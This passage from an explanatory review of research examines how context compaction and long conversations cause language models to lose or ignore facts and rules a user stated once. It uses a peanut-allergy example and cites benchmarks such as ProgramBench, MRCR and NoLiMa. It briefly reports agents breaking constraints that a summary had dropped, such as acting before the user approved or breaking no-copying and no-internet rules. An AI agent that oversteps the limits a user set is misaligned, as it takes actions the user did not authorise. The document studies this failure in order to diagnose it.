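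Models sometimes still followed a rule after losing it. When gpt-oss-120b had to choose between a reply that followed the real rule and one that broke it, it chose correctly 80% to 86% of the time after compaction, and 93% to 98% of the time when the rule was added back at the end. Many of these rules may describe what a sensible programmer would do anyway, but a model is less likely to account for a personal detail, such as an allergy, without being told.

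### Whether the model would have used the fact

Blaming the software assumes that the model would have followed the rule if the software had kept it. Wang and colleagues tested this on six of their artificial rules. They gave gpt-oss-120b a request that each rule applied to and varied the text before the request. In one version the model chose between two answers, and in the other it wrote its own reply or used a tool. The table gives the percentage of replies that followed the rule, excluding those in the second version that the judge couldn't classify.

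| Text before the request | Choice of two answers | Free reply |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript without the rule | 43.3 | 27.8 |
| Full transcript with the rule | 66.0 | 73.4 |
| Summary of the transcript with the rule | 49.3 | 31.8 |
| Summary, then the rule | 97.0 | 99.7 |

In the free replies, compaction removed nearly all the benefit of stating the rule. Compliance fell from 73.4% to 31.8%, close to the 27.8% the model achieved without ever seeing the rule. This drop is the paper's strongest evidence that the software is responsible.

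However, the model followed the rule only 73.4% of the time with the full transcript, compared with 99.7% when the rule came right before the request. No software had deleted anything from the full transcript, so the 26-point gap must have another cause, such as weak attention to distant text or a failure to apply the rule. When the model had a choice of two answers, its score fell more from distance (31 points) than from compaction (17 points).

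Two weaker models did better after compaction. On the full set of rules, when choosing between two answers, Qwen3-30B-A3B followed the rule 45.7% of the time with the full transcript and 59.8% with the summary. Gemma-4-E4B's score rose from 39.3% to 45.8%. A rule that makes it into a summary of several hundred tokens is much easier to find than one at the start of a 100,000-token transcript. The shorter text may also have helped, whether or not it contained the rule.

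### Losing rules over repeated compactions

Agents that work for hours may compact their context many times. Salle and colleagues studied this with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on a test called ProgramBench. The agent receives a working program and its documentation and must rebuild the program from scratch. The first message contains three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation.

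The summarization prompt called for "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". Claude Sonnet 5 then checked each summary for the three rules. On average, the summaries left out 0.92 of the three rules at the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. After the first compaction, each summary draws on an earlier summary instead of the original message, so a rule that has been left out is unlikely to reappear.

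The models differed enormously, as this table of results over all compactions shows.

| Model | Average number of rules missing | Share of rules kept | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 83% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 41% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 9% | 80% |

Differences between the models may exaggerate the loss over time. When the software compacted at 160,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 went through about five compactions per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28. The averages for later compactions therefore come mostly from the two OpenAI models, which were already losing more than one rule at the first compaction. This change in the mix of models probably explains some of the rise in the average from 0.92 to 2.65.

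Losing the rules had little effect on the agents' test scores, so a developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that compaction was harmless. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores on three long tests stayed about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. An agent can usually work out what it was building by rereading its files, but the files don't record that it must stay off the internet.

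#### Real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues then examined 44 recorded sessions between people and a coding agent in which the software had compacted the conversation at least once. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 269 instructions that were still in force just before a compaction and checked whether the next summary included each one. It found that the summaries kept 81% and lost 19%. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, put the loss at 24.5%.

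The loss rate depended heavily on the kind of instruction. The summaries dropped 6.2% of instructions about features to build, such as a warning that should appear under certain conditions. They dropped 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between stages, and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could change, such as "don't touch X".

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. The agent needs to know what to build, but it can continue even if it forgets to ask for permission. Their data fit this explanation, though they did not test it directly. Yue's request was vulnerable to this kind of loss because "suggest what you would delete" describes the task, while "don't action until I tell you to" restricts how the agent may carry it out.

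#### Whether agents break the rules they lose

The same researchers checked whether agents later broke the rules that summaries had dropped. On ProgramBench, they looked at runs in which the agent had broken no rules before the first compaction, and counted each rule at each compaction as a separate case. Agents broke the rule in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary had dropped it (23 of 3,940) and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it (3 of 1,040). In the real sessions, agents broke 29% of the dropped instructions that became relevant again (7 of 24) and 19% of the kept ones (26 of 137).

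Both comparisons point in the expected direction, but either difference could easily be due to chance. Half of the dropped instructions in the real sessions never became relevant again. Claude Opus 4.6 also broke rules for reasons unrelated to compaction, since in 10 of its 12 runs with violations it had broken one before the first summary. The inbox experiment gives clearer evidence of harm, probably because the agent could break the rule with each new email.

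### Details that the summary has no room for

A summary can also lose plain facts. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 invented measurements of how strongly drugs act on their targets. It retrieved the values almost perfectly while the list was in its context window. The researchers then had it compress the list from 111,000 characters to about 3,000 and asked for 20 of the values. It gave 40% correctly. For the other 60%, it replied that it no longer had the value instead of making one up, so a user who asked would at least find out that the fact was gone.

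The 60% figure almost certainly understates the loss across the whole list. A 60% loss would leave 800 of the 2,000 facts, and a summary of 3,000 characters couldn't hold that many drug names, targets and values. The test was a single run of 20 questions, so the model may have been lucky in what it was asked. In a second experiment in the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 25% of the questions after the text had shrunk to half its length, and none at a fifth, a tenth or a twentieth. Claude Opus answered 80% at half the length and 45% at a fifth, but only 5% at a twentieth.

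A dense list of measurements is the worst case for a summary, because every item matters and none can be inferred from the rest. Conversation contains far more text that a summary can safely leave out than such a list does. Zahn and Chana tested this with a simulated project discussion of 88 turns, where the user mentioned each of 20 decisions once. The decisions included the client's veto of the database software Redis after an incident, and a requirement that the program retry a failed request seven times instead of the usual three.

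They summarized the conversation, added more work, summarized the result, and did the same once more. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Rounds of compaction | Total compression | Decisions kept | Partly kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 17 times | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% | 1% | 53% |

This conversation was only 23,000 characters long, about half the length of the cooking conversation, and each decision came up once in passing. It is probably the closest of these tests to an ordinary chat. A single compaction did little damage, but three compactions lost more than half of the decisions. The number of compactions and the amount of compression rose together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

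Zahn and Chana also report that after losing a decision, the model continued confidently with the usual choice, such as three retries. The user had mentioned each decision because it differed from the usual choice. A model that has lost the fact about the peanut allergy would likewise write a normal Thai menu, which often includes peanuts.

### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Wang and colleagues found that compaction kept 17% of rules, while Salle and colleagues found that it kept 81% in real sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The choice of model could account for most of the difference. On ProgramBench, with the same software, prompt and rules, retention ranged from 9% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 83% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the results in the 17% average come from small or open models and from methods that don't write a summary.

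The amount of compression probably mattered too. The summaries in the 17% study were on average 182 times shorter than the originals, whereas Zahn and Chana found that 91% of decisions survived when the text was nine times shorter. Salle and colleagues don't report the compression for the real sessions, so this part of the comparison is uncertain.

The rules also differed. The 15 artificial rules came in the first message, as far as possible from the request for a summary, and often had nothing to do with the surrounding text. In the real sessions, people gave instructions about the work in progress at various points. More than a third of these instructions described features to build, which summaries rarely drop. Without those, retention in the real sessions falls from 81% to about 74%. Summaries can still drop most natural rules, though. The six methods that the researchers tried on both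 kinds kept about 20% of the GitHub rules on average, compared with about 6% of the artificial ones. Like the artificial rules, the GitHub rules came at the very start of long transcripts, and the same small and open models wrote the summaries.

The two studies also counted survival differently. Wang and colleagues counted a rule as kept only if the summary still stated it as an instruction, in whatever words. Salle and colleagues also accepted a summary that clearly implied it. A summary that mentions "drafts awaiting the user's approval" might pass only the looser test. This difference is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because switching to a stricter judge lowered the 81% only to 75.5%.

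Neither figure applies directly to the peanut allergy, because both studies tested instructions and the user at turn 2 didn't give one. If the software wrote its summary while the user was asking about the nephew's birthday, the allergy would be irrelevant to the current task, and these summaries tended to lose that kind of information. But a model might recognize that an allergy is more important than a preference for metric units. None of these experiments tested a medical detail mentioned in passing.

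## Can models still find a fact that remains in the context window?

If the model still receives the allergy remark at turn 60 but writes a menu with peanuts, the model has made the mistake, not the software. The frequency of such mistakes depends partly on how well models find information in long texts. Researchers test this by hiding a fact in a text that fits in the context window, then asking a question that depends on it. Because the model receives the whole text, a wrong answer means that it missed the fact or misused it.

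Scores on these tests range from 0% to 100%. They depend heavily on the model, the wording of the question, and the number of other passages that resemble the hidden fact.

### A planted sentence that matches the question

The best-known test is needle-in-a-haystack, which the developer Greg Kamradt released in 2023. The model reads a long series of essays by the investor Paul Graham with one added sentence, the needle, and then answers a question about that sentence. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from the retrieval software company Chroma, describes this as simple matching because the question and the needle share words. Leading models now get nearly perfect scores.

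The needle also tends to stand out. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on claims about whole novels, notes that the planted sentence is easier to find because it is unrelated to the text around it. A remark about peanuts would also stand out among messages about a leaking dishwasher, but less so in a long discussion of recipes. RULER, a set of tests from 2024, added other kinds of needles and further artificial tasks.

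*Lost in the Middle* (2024), an early study by Nelson Liu and colleagues, also found that models used information best when it came near the beginning or end of a long text and worst when it came in the middle. The allergy at turn 2 would be near the beginning, where models did better.

Newer tests give mixed results on whether a fact's position matters. Chroma tried the needle in 11 positions and found no notable difference between them. In another task, models had to copy a long string of one repeated word that contained a single different word, and they placed that word correctly most often when it came near the beginning. Zahn and Chana found that models did no worse on facts in the middle of a long list. They suggest that a fact with one clear answer is easier to find than the kind of passage used in the 2024 tests, which was only somewhat relevant to the question. If so, position should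 matter less for "What am I allergic to?" than for a request that involves the allergy only indirectly.

### One measurement among 7,000

A single odd sentence in a pile of essays is easy to spot, so Zahn and Chana filled the whole context window with facts of the same kind. They reused the invented drug measurements from their compaction experiment, this time without compaction. Each line gave how strongly one numbered compound acts on one numbered target, such as 47.3 for compound DRG-0042 and target TGT-017. They then asked for the value of one pair and counted an answer as correct only if the number matched exactly.

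Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly with lists of 10 to 2,000 facts and with a list of 7,000. The longest list took up 194,984 tokens, or 97.5% of the model's context window. The researchers repeated the test with five different random selections. In one of them, the model got one of 30 questions wrong at 3,000 facts and one of 30 wrong at 5,000.

The researchers asked only 30 questions per selection at the larger sizes, which makes 150 questions about a list of 7,000. A perfect score on 150 questions is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%, so "every fact" would overstate the result.

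The model also handled a separate list of 1,000 facts chosen to be confusing. Many lines differed only in the name of a gene mutation, but the model never gave the value for the wrong mutation. The question named both the compound and the target, which was evidently enough for the model to find the right line. This result counts against a simple version of attention dilution.

Accuracy was still 100% at 7,200 facts, but by 7,400 the list had outgrown the window and Anthropic's servers rejected the requests as too large. A developer would see an error message, whereas a chat app would more likely truncate or compact the text.

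GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did far worse. With 3,000 facts, or about 81,000 tokens, it answered nothing correctly in any of the five selections, although the list fitted within its 128,000-token window. With 1,000 facts, it scored 93% on one selection and 0% on the other four. A model that was gradually losing track of facts would get some right in every selection. Zahn and Chana suggest that GPT-4o may have hit a hard limit or systematically refused to answer, and either seems more likely than forgetting. These results are therefore poor evidence of how much GPT-4o could find in a long text.

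### The second poem about tapirs

Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) tests whether a model can keep similar requests apart in a long conversation. The user in these artificial conversations makes several nearly identical requests, and at the end the model has to reproduce its answer to one of them. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". The hardest version in OpenAI's set has eight nearly identical requests.

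All the poems are about tapirs, so the model can't find the right one by matching words alone. It has to work out which came second and copy it without mixing in lines from the others. A program scores the copy by how closely it matches the original, so an average of 74% doesn't mean that 74% of the copies were right.

The table gives scores on the eight-request version. The scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Those for the two older models come from the blog of CodingFleet, a software company, which reproduces a table that OpenAI published with GPT-5.5.

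| Tokens in the conversation | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000–8,000 | 97.3 | 98.1 | – | – |
| 8,000–16,000 | 91.4 | 93.0 | – | – |
| 32,000–64,000 | 90.5 | 90.0 | – | – |
| 64,000–128,000 | 86.0 | 83.1 | – | – |
| 128,000–256,000 | 79.3 | 87.5 | – | – |
| 256,000–512,000 | 57.5 | 81.5 | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| 512,000–1 million | 36.6 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 96.3 |

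GPT-5.4 scored about 60 points lower in the longest conversations than in the shortest. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.5 in the longest conversations, but GPT-6 Astra did nearly as well in them as in the shortest. Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the field's ongoing challenges, which seems fair on this test.

Other companies' models had the same weakness earlier in 2026. In the table that CodingFleet reproduces, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59.2% at 128,000–256,000 tokens to 32.2% in the longest conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84.9% to 26.3%. OpenAI's September table has no MRCR scores for any Claude or Gemini model, so it doesn't show whether they have caught up.

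OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, which is how much the model works through a problem before it answers. A chatbot that replies within a second or two may not score as high.

### When the question shares no words with the fact

In the tests so far, the prompt contains words that the model can look for in the context. A question about compound DRG-0042 contains the compound's name, and a request for a poem about tapirs contains the word "tapirs". NoLiMa (short for "no literal matching"), a test that Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025, removes this help.

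*Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the sentence "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" is hidden in irrelevant text from books, and the model must answer "Which character has been to Dresden?" The sentence and the question share no important words, so the model has to connect the opera house with Dresden. The score is the share of correct answers.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports how two small open models did on NoLiMa and on QA-1, an ordinary question-answering test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

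| Tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | Qwen3-4B, QA-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 36.7 | 86.4 | 30.6 | 85.2 |
| 8,000 | 32.9 | 82.4 | 19.4 | 80.0 |
| 16,000 | 27.2 | 80.8 | 10.3 | 77.0 |
| 32,000 | 17.2 | 77.0 | 4.0 | 75.4 |

As the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B each lost just over a tenth of their score on ordinary questions. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B lost more than half of its score and Qwen3-4B lost almost nine-tenths.

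Some of these failures have nothing to do with length. A small model may lack the outside knowledge a question requires, such as where the Semper Opera House is. Chroma calculates that 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions depend on such knowledge, which could explain why scores are already low at 4,000 tokens. But a model's knowledge is the same at any length, so the further decline between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens must come from the added text.

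The same paper tries to fix the problem by adjusting how the model represents word positions based on the question. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. The hidden sentence was in the text all along, so many of the original model's misses must have come from how it read the text. Even with the fix, the score at 32,000 tokens was only about half the score at 4,000.

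#### Varying the similarity

Chroma tried to separate the effect of wording from the need for outside knowledge. One of its questions was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" Its researchers wrote eight needles that answered this question, some closer to its wording than others. The needles scored from 0.445 to 0.775 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, averaged over five programs. The researchers hid each needle in text of eight different lengths, taken from Paul Graham's essays or research papers, and tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

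In short texts, the better models found even the planted facts that least resembled the question. As the text grew, scores fell for all the facts, but faster for those less similar to the question. The same model could answer the same question in a short text, so the longer text must have caused the failure.

This supports the attention account's prediction that extra text overwhelms weak matches before strong ones. But Chroma did not examine the models' attention and says it can't explain the decline. Chroma also sells an alternative to putting everything in the context window, so it has some interest in the result, though it has published the code for others to check.

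The models in Chroma's report date from 2025 or earlier, and the two Qwen models are small. Evidence of this kind is scarce for the newest large models. GPT-6 Astra has near-perfect scores on MRCR, the only long-context test in OpenAI's announcement of the model, but the request in MRCR names what the model has to find.

### Sentences that nearly answer the question

A conversation about food may mention several people's allergies. To test the effect of such similar statements, Chroma added sentences that nearly answered the question about writing advice. One gave a college professor's advice, another gave the classmate's worst advice, and a third gave advice the speaker no longer believed in.

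One lookalike lowered the scores, and four lowered them further. The drop was larger in longer texts, and some lookalikes lowered scores much more than others. *UNREAL* (2026) reports a similar result on NoLiMa. The right passage was always present, but other passages that resembled the question caused more errors than the same number of random ones, and the gap widened as the researchers added more passages.

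A nephew's egg allergy may therefore make the user's own allergy harder to find than any amount of talk about a dishwasher would. Zahn and Chana's list of 1,000 confusable facts shows that similar facts needn't be a problem when the question identifies exactly the right one. "What am I allergic to?" does this fairly well because it asks about the user, but a request for a dinner menu doesn't specify whose allergy matters.

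When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

All 18 models Chroma tested did better at finding a needle among randomly shuffled sentences than in the original essays. Chroma had expected the opposite, because a needle wouldn't interrupt anything in shuffled text. Nobody has a good explanation for this. The result suggests that tests built from random scraps could overstate how well models do in a real conversation, which has a logical order.

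### A real question about an old conversation

Chroma's most realistic test used LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories between a user and a chatbot. Chroma removed questions that were ambiguous or impossible to answer, which left 306. Some were about facts that had changed, others involved dates, and others required details from several conversations.

Each model answered every question twice, once with the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and agreed with human graders more than 99% of the time.

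Every model did significantly better with the short version than with the full history. Models that worked through the problem before answering improved on both versions, but a gap remained. The full history contained every fact, but the models had to find the relevant parts and sometimes failed.

The gap was largest for Claude models, mostly because they declined to answer. In one case, the user asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the chat history did not provide the dates.

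Claude gave the same kind of reply in Zahn and Chana's compaction experiment, where the summary had left out the information. Only a record of the text the model received can show whether the model or the software caused the failure.

### From finding an allergy to noticing that it matters

The question "What am I allergic to?" is easier for the model because it uses nearly the same word as the remark at turn 2, has one short answer, and makes clear that the answer is in something the user has said. The task is close to the original needle test, and a current model should nearly always answer correctly in a conversation of 10,000 tokens.

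"Could I eat satay?" is harder and resembles a NoLiMa question, because answering it requires the knowledge that satay usually comes with peanut sauce. But the words "could I" still suggest that something about the user might rule the dish out, which gives the model a cue to search the conversation for it.

"Plan a Thai dinner menu for Saturday" gives no such hint. A model has to consult the text to identify which character has been to Dresden, but it can write a good Thai menu without consulting the conversation. If it overlooks the allergy, no missing information will stop it from finishing the menu and might make it look again. It has to check, unprompted, whether anything the user has said affects the meal, and none of the tests above measures whether it does.

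Results from Zahn and Chana suggest that finding a fact can get much harder when the question doesn't name it directly. Each of their 19 questions required two facts from a list of 500, such as the measurement for "the drug that inhibits both EGFR and ALK". The model had to identify the drug and then look up its value. With the whole list in its context window, it answered 6 of the 19 questions correctly (31.6%). The list was only about 14,000 tokens long, while in the one-step test Claude Sonnet 4.5 found single values almost perfectly in lists fourteen times as long.

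When a separate program fetched the relevant facts, the score rose to 78.9% (15 of 19). So the model could usually combine the two facts once it had them, and most of its difficulty was in finding them. The sample is small, but the drop from nearly 100% is far too large to be due to chance.

The Thai menu example also takes two steps, from the menu to the dishes and from the dishes to the allergy. It is easier because the conversation contains one important allergy rather than 500 similar measurements, but harder because, unlike the drug question, it doesn't indicate that there are two things to find.

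### What a near-perfect score rules out

If GPT-6 Astra can pick out one of eight nearly identical requests in half a million tokens, as its high MRCR score suggests, it is very unlikely to have trouble locating a remark in a conversation of 10,000 tokens. When a model like this puts peanuts on the menu in an ordinary chat despite the user's earlier remark, it is more likely that the software removed the remark, that the model didn't search for it, or that the model found it but didn't act on it.

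The scores don't show how common those failures are, because models with good retrieval scores have failed in short conversations. GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% on MRCR at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but did noticeably worse in Zhu and Yuan's tests at turn 50, when the conversations were probably about that long. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but an inability to find the rule is unlikely to explain the lower score, since the rule is easier to locate than the right poem among eight. The models in PrefEval ignored most preferences after only a thousand tokens, a length at which modern models do well on almost all retrieval tests.

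A model may perform worse in a longer text even when it finds the right passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) makes that claim in its title. The tests by Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. In them, gpt-oss-120b followed a rule far less reliably when it appeared at the start of a long transcript than when it appeared just before the request.

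OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes treated a new message as a new goal and lost track of "the original request or earlier constraints", and that GPT-6 Astra is better at keeping track of them. This is closer to the problem of losing a fact the user stated once, but OpenAI gives no test score for it.

MRCR also rewards exact copying. Reproducing the second tapir poem perfectly shows that a model can keep similar things apart, which is useful when a user says "go back to the second version". But MRCR doesn't test whether the model can tell if the poem is relevant. It also doesn't test whether the model can detect that the user later changed their mind, since the original text is always the right answer.

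### An experiment that would separate the model's share from the software's

The existing tests differ in model, text, question and scoring, so a difference between their results can't be attributed to any one of these. A better experiment would repeat the comparison of final messages in the cooking conversation at several lengths and change nothing else.

Researchers would take many conversations like that one and pad copies of each to 2,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 tokens with other plausible requests from the same user. They would then send the whole transcript to the model and record exactly what it received.

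Each copy would end with one of four messages:

| Final message | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| "What am I allergic to?" | The model can't find the remark even with a strong hint |
| "Could I eat satay?" | The model can't connect the remark with a dish |
| "Plan a Thai dinner menu for Saturday" | Any of the above, or the model didn't look for the remark or didn't act on it |
| The same menu request, with the allergy repeated in it | The model can't apply the fact even when it has nothing to find |

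If the menu scores fell as the conversation grew while the scores for the first and last messages stayed near 100%, the problem would be how the model reads long text. The satay question would then help to locate the problem. If its scores fell too, the model would be having trouble making the connection. If they didn't, the model could make the connection when asked but was failing to do so unprompted. If the menu scores were equally poor at every length, then length wouldn't be the problem, and a longer context window, or a model that read it better, wouldn't help.

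To measure how much of the drop in the menu score comes from the software, the researchers would run the same conversations through a finished chat app built on the same model. Any further drop would come from the app if its system prompt and reasoning effort matched those in the first test.

It would also help to know whether the model used the remark or guessed. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to texts of 10,000 to a million characters and has the model cite the hidden sentence as well as answer the question. The same method would work for the first two messages but not for the menu, because asking the model to cite what the user has said would prompt it to look for the remark.

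The experiment would need about 430 conversations at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, if each length used different conversations. Zhu and Yuan based their retention curve for GPT-5.4 on 40 conversations.

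## What drives the loss, and does it keep growing?

A longer version of the cooking conversation would normally contain more turns, more text and more remarks similar to the one about the allergy, and any of the three could make a model do worse. Researchers also disagree about whether the loss keeps growing. Some expect a model to lose a little more of what the user said with every turn, while others find that the loss stops after the first few turns.

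### The case that drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that a model drifts from the user's goal up to a point and then stays there. At every turn they gave the same conversation to the model under test and to a reference model, GPT-4.1. They then compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to each possible next token, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

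D = sum over all tokens of q × log(q / p)

Here q is the tested model's probability for a token and p is the reference model's. D is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and grows as the tested model gives more probability to tokens that have low probability under the reference model.

In one task, a model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as an academic tone and exactly three bullet points, while the user pushed for a chattier style. In the other, the model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, in simulated shopping and airline conversations from the τ-bench test. In both tasks, D moved up and down without climbing steadily.

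To explain this, the researchers described the change from one turn to the next with a straight line:

change in D = a + b × D + random noise

The constant a raises D by the same amount each turn. If b is negative, it lowers D, and by more as D grows. The two effects cancel at the equilibrium, where D equals −a/b.

Suppose a is 4 and b is −0.5, and ignore the noise. A conversation that starts at D = 0 moves to 4, then 6, 7, 7.5 and 7.75, approaching the equilibrium of 8, which is −4/−0.5. One that starts at 12 falls to 10, 9 and 8.5, and also approaches 8. A reminder that cut a to 3 would lower the equilibrium to 6.

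Dongre and colleagues estimated a and b with and without reminders of the original goal, and calculated these equilibria:

| Model | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 20.4 | 17.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1, compared with itself | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The equilibrium of LLaMA-3.1-70B rose, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift. The τ-bench results are better evidence that reminders help. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence of all three models tested there by 6% to 12%, and another model, acting as judge, rated all three closer to their goals.

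### Why the equilibrium is hard to establish

The straight-line fit is a weak test of the theory, because almost any noisy series gives a negative b. An unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one whether or not anything is pulling it back. For example, the values 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, 5, 4 and 6 trend upward, but the same fit gives a b of −0.71 and an equilibrium of 4.1.

If the values were independent random numbers around a fixed average, b would be about −1 and the line would account for about half of the variation in the changes. For LLaMA-3.1-70B without reminders, b was −1.05 and the line accounted for 49%. This looks like noise around a steady level, which is consistent with drift not growing over eight turns. But it gives no evidence of a force that would keep the level steady over eighty turns.

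The fit for LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders has a different problem. Its b was −2.44, and when b is below −2, each swing overshoots the equilibrium by more than the last, so the process would never settle at 17.6.

The study also covered no more than about ten turns. It tested older open models, which played the user in the more realistic task, so the results may not carry over to a current chatbot in its usual role. It used GPT-4.1 as the standard of good behavior, and a different reference could give different levels. D also covers every word of a reply, so a Thai menu that was sensible except for one satay dish would barely raise D.

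A plateau can also be very low. In the PrefEval tests, Claude 3 Sonnet's compliance leveled off at 8%, whereas retention in Zhu and Yuan's short conversations stayed near 90%.

Kruthof scored two models turn by turn as a user pressed for changes to a research proposal. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of proposals that stretched or broke a limit was 42% at turn 1, 79% at turn 2 and 87% at turn 5, so most of the increase came after the first push. GPT-5.4's adherence to the limits hardly changed. Kruthof concludes that the equilibrium account only partly fits, because the proposals kept getting more complicated after adherence had leveled off.

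### Twelve facts and 200 turns of distraction

A much longer test found no decline. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (December 2025) gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules to remember, such as a project's codename. Every later user message contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text, some of which contradicted the facts. Each model then had to summarize the session or answer a question that depended on the facts.

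GPT-4o still had all 12 facts right at turn 142, when Ma and Liu stopped for lack of time. DeepSeek had all 12 right at turn 200. The researchers had expected the models to start forgetting or mixing up the facts, perhaps after dozens of turns, and called the result surprising.

However, GPT-4o often repeated these facts word for word in its summaries, so they weren't really stated only once, and a copy was usually only a turn or two away. It was also clear from the start that the models had to remember the facts, and the test mostly measured recall.

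The conversations may also have been too long for the models' context windows. At 600 words a message, 142 messages come to about 114,000 tokens, which leaves little of GPT-4o's 128,000-token window for its replies. For DeepSeek, 200 messages come to 160,000 tokens, and the researchers only assumed that its window was large enough. If the software dropped the opening message, the model could have copied the facts from its latest summary. The paper also mentions no repeat runs. Still, the test shows that a model can retain a fact for a very long time when the conversation keeps bringing it up.

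### Whether the number of turns matters

The number of turns seems to matter less than their content. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, found no meaningful relationship between the number of turns and a model's score. But its conversations were short relative to the models' context windows, and the earlier replies in them had been checked for errors.

In one condition of Kruthof's study, the user wrote only "Continue." for the same number of turns. On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence averaged 3.77 for proposals written in one reply, 3.66 after these neutral turns and 3.45 after turns with pressure. The neutral score comes from a slightly different set of judges, so the gap between 3.77 and 3.66 is uncertain, and even "Continue." prompts a model to add things. Still, the content of the user's messages seems to have lowered adherence more than their number did.

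The model's own earlier replies matter too. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced each earlier reply from the model with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. In a second version, they repeated the word until each replacement matched the original reply's length. Across 264 conversations, the short replacements raised the average score by 6.9 points out of 100 and the long ones by 6.8. The improvement therefore came from removing the replies' content, since length made almost no difference.

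The same researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement led to a better final answer, but most replacements changed nothing. A reply's distance from the end had almost no bearing on whether replacing it helped. Some of these gains came from running the conversation again, but in a smaller test that controlled for this, replacement still added 8.5 points. A few bad replies, early or late in the conversation, seem to cause most of the loss, and the results are hard to reconcile with a steady loss at every turn.

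Replacing all the replies in the full set of nearly 3,000 conversations raised scores on tool-use tasks by 22 points. It lowered scores on programming tasks by 13 points, presumably because the model needed the code it had already written.

### Length by itself

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* makes the strongest case that extra text does harm even when it contains nothing distracting. The researchers put the information needed for a problem at the start of the context, the question at the end, and irrelevant essays in between. With 30,000 tokens in total, Llama-3.1-8B could recite the information and the question exactly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions, but its accuracy on them fell by 24%.

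They then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. Even when the information came right before the question, it fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B. Finally, they masked the filler so the models couldn't attend to it, but kept the gap between the information and the question the same. At 30,000 masked tokens, both models had lost at least 7.9 points on every task.

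Larger commercial models held up better. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school math, 1 on general knowledge, and none on adding up a few numbers from a list. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on the math. Claude lost 68 points on general knowledge, but its results are doubtful because the paper prints identical figures for it on two tasks.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes the masking result. Masking a passage leaves a jump in the position numbers a model uses to track word order, and such jumps don't occur in training. Liu hid the sentence "The secret code of the river is 4821" among random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence, and asked for the code. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time with the filler visible, but only 48% to 54% of the time with it masked. The loss from masking therefore can't be taken as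 the effect of length.

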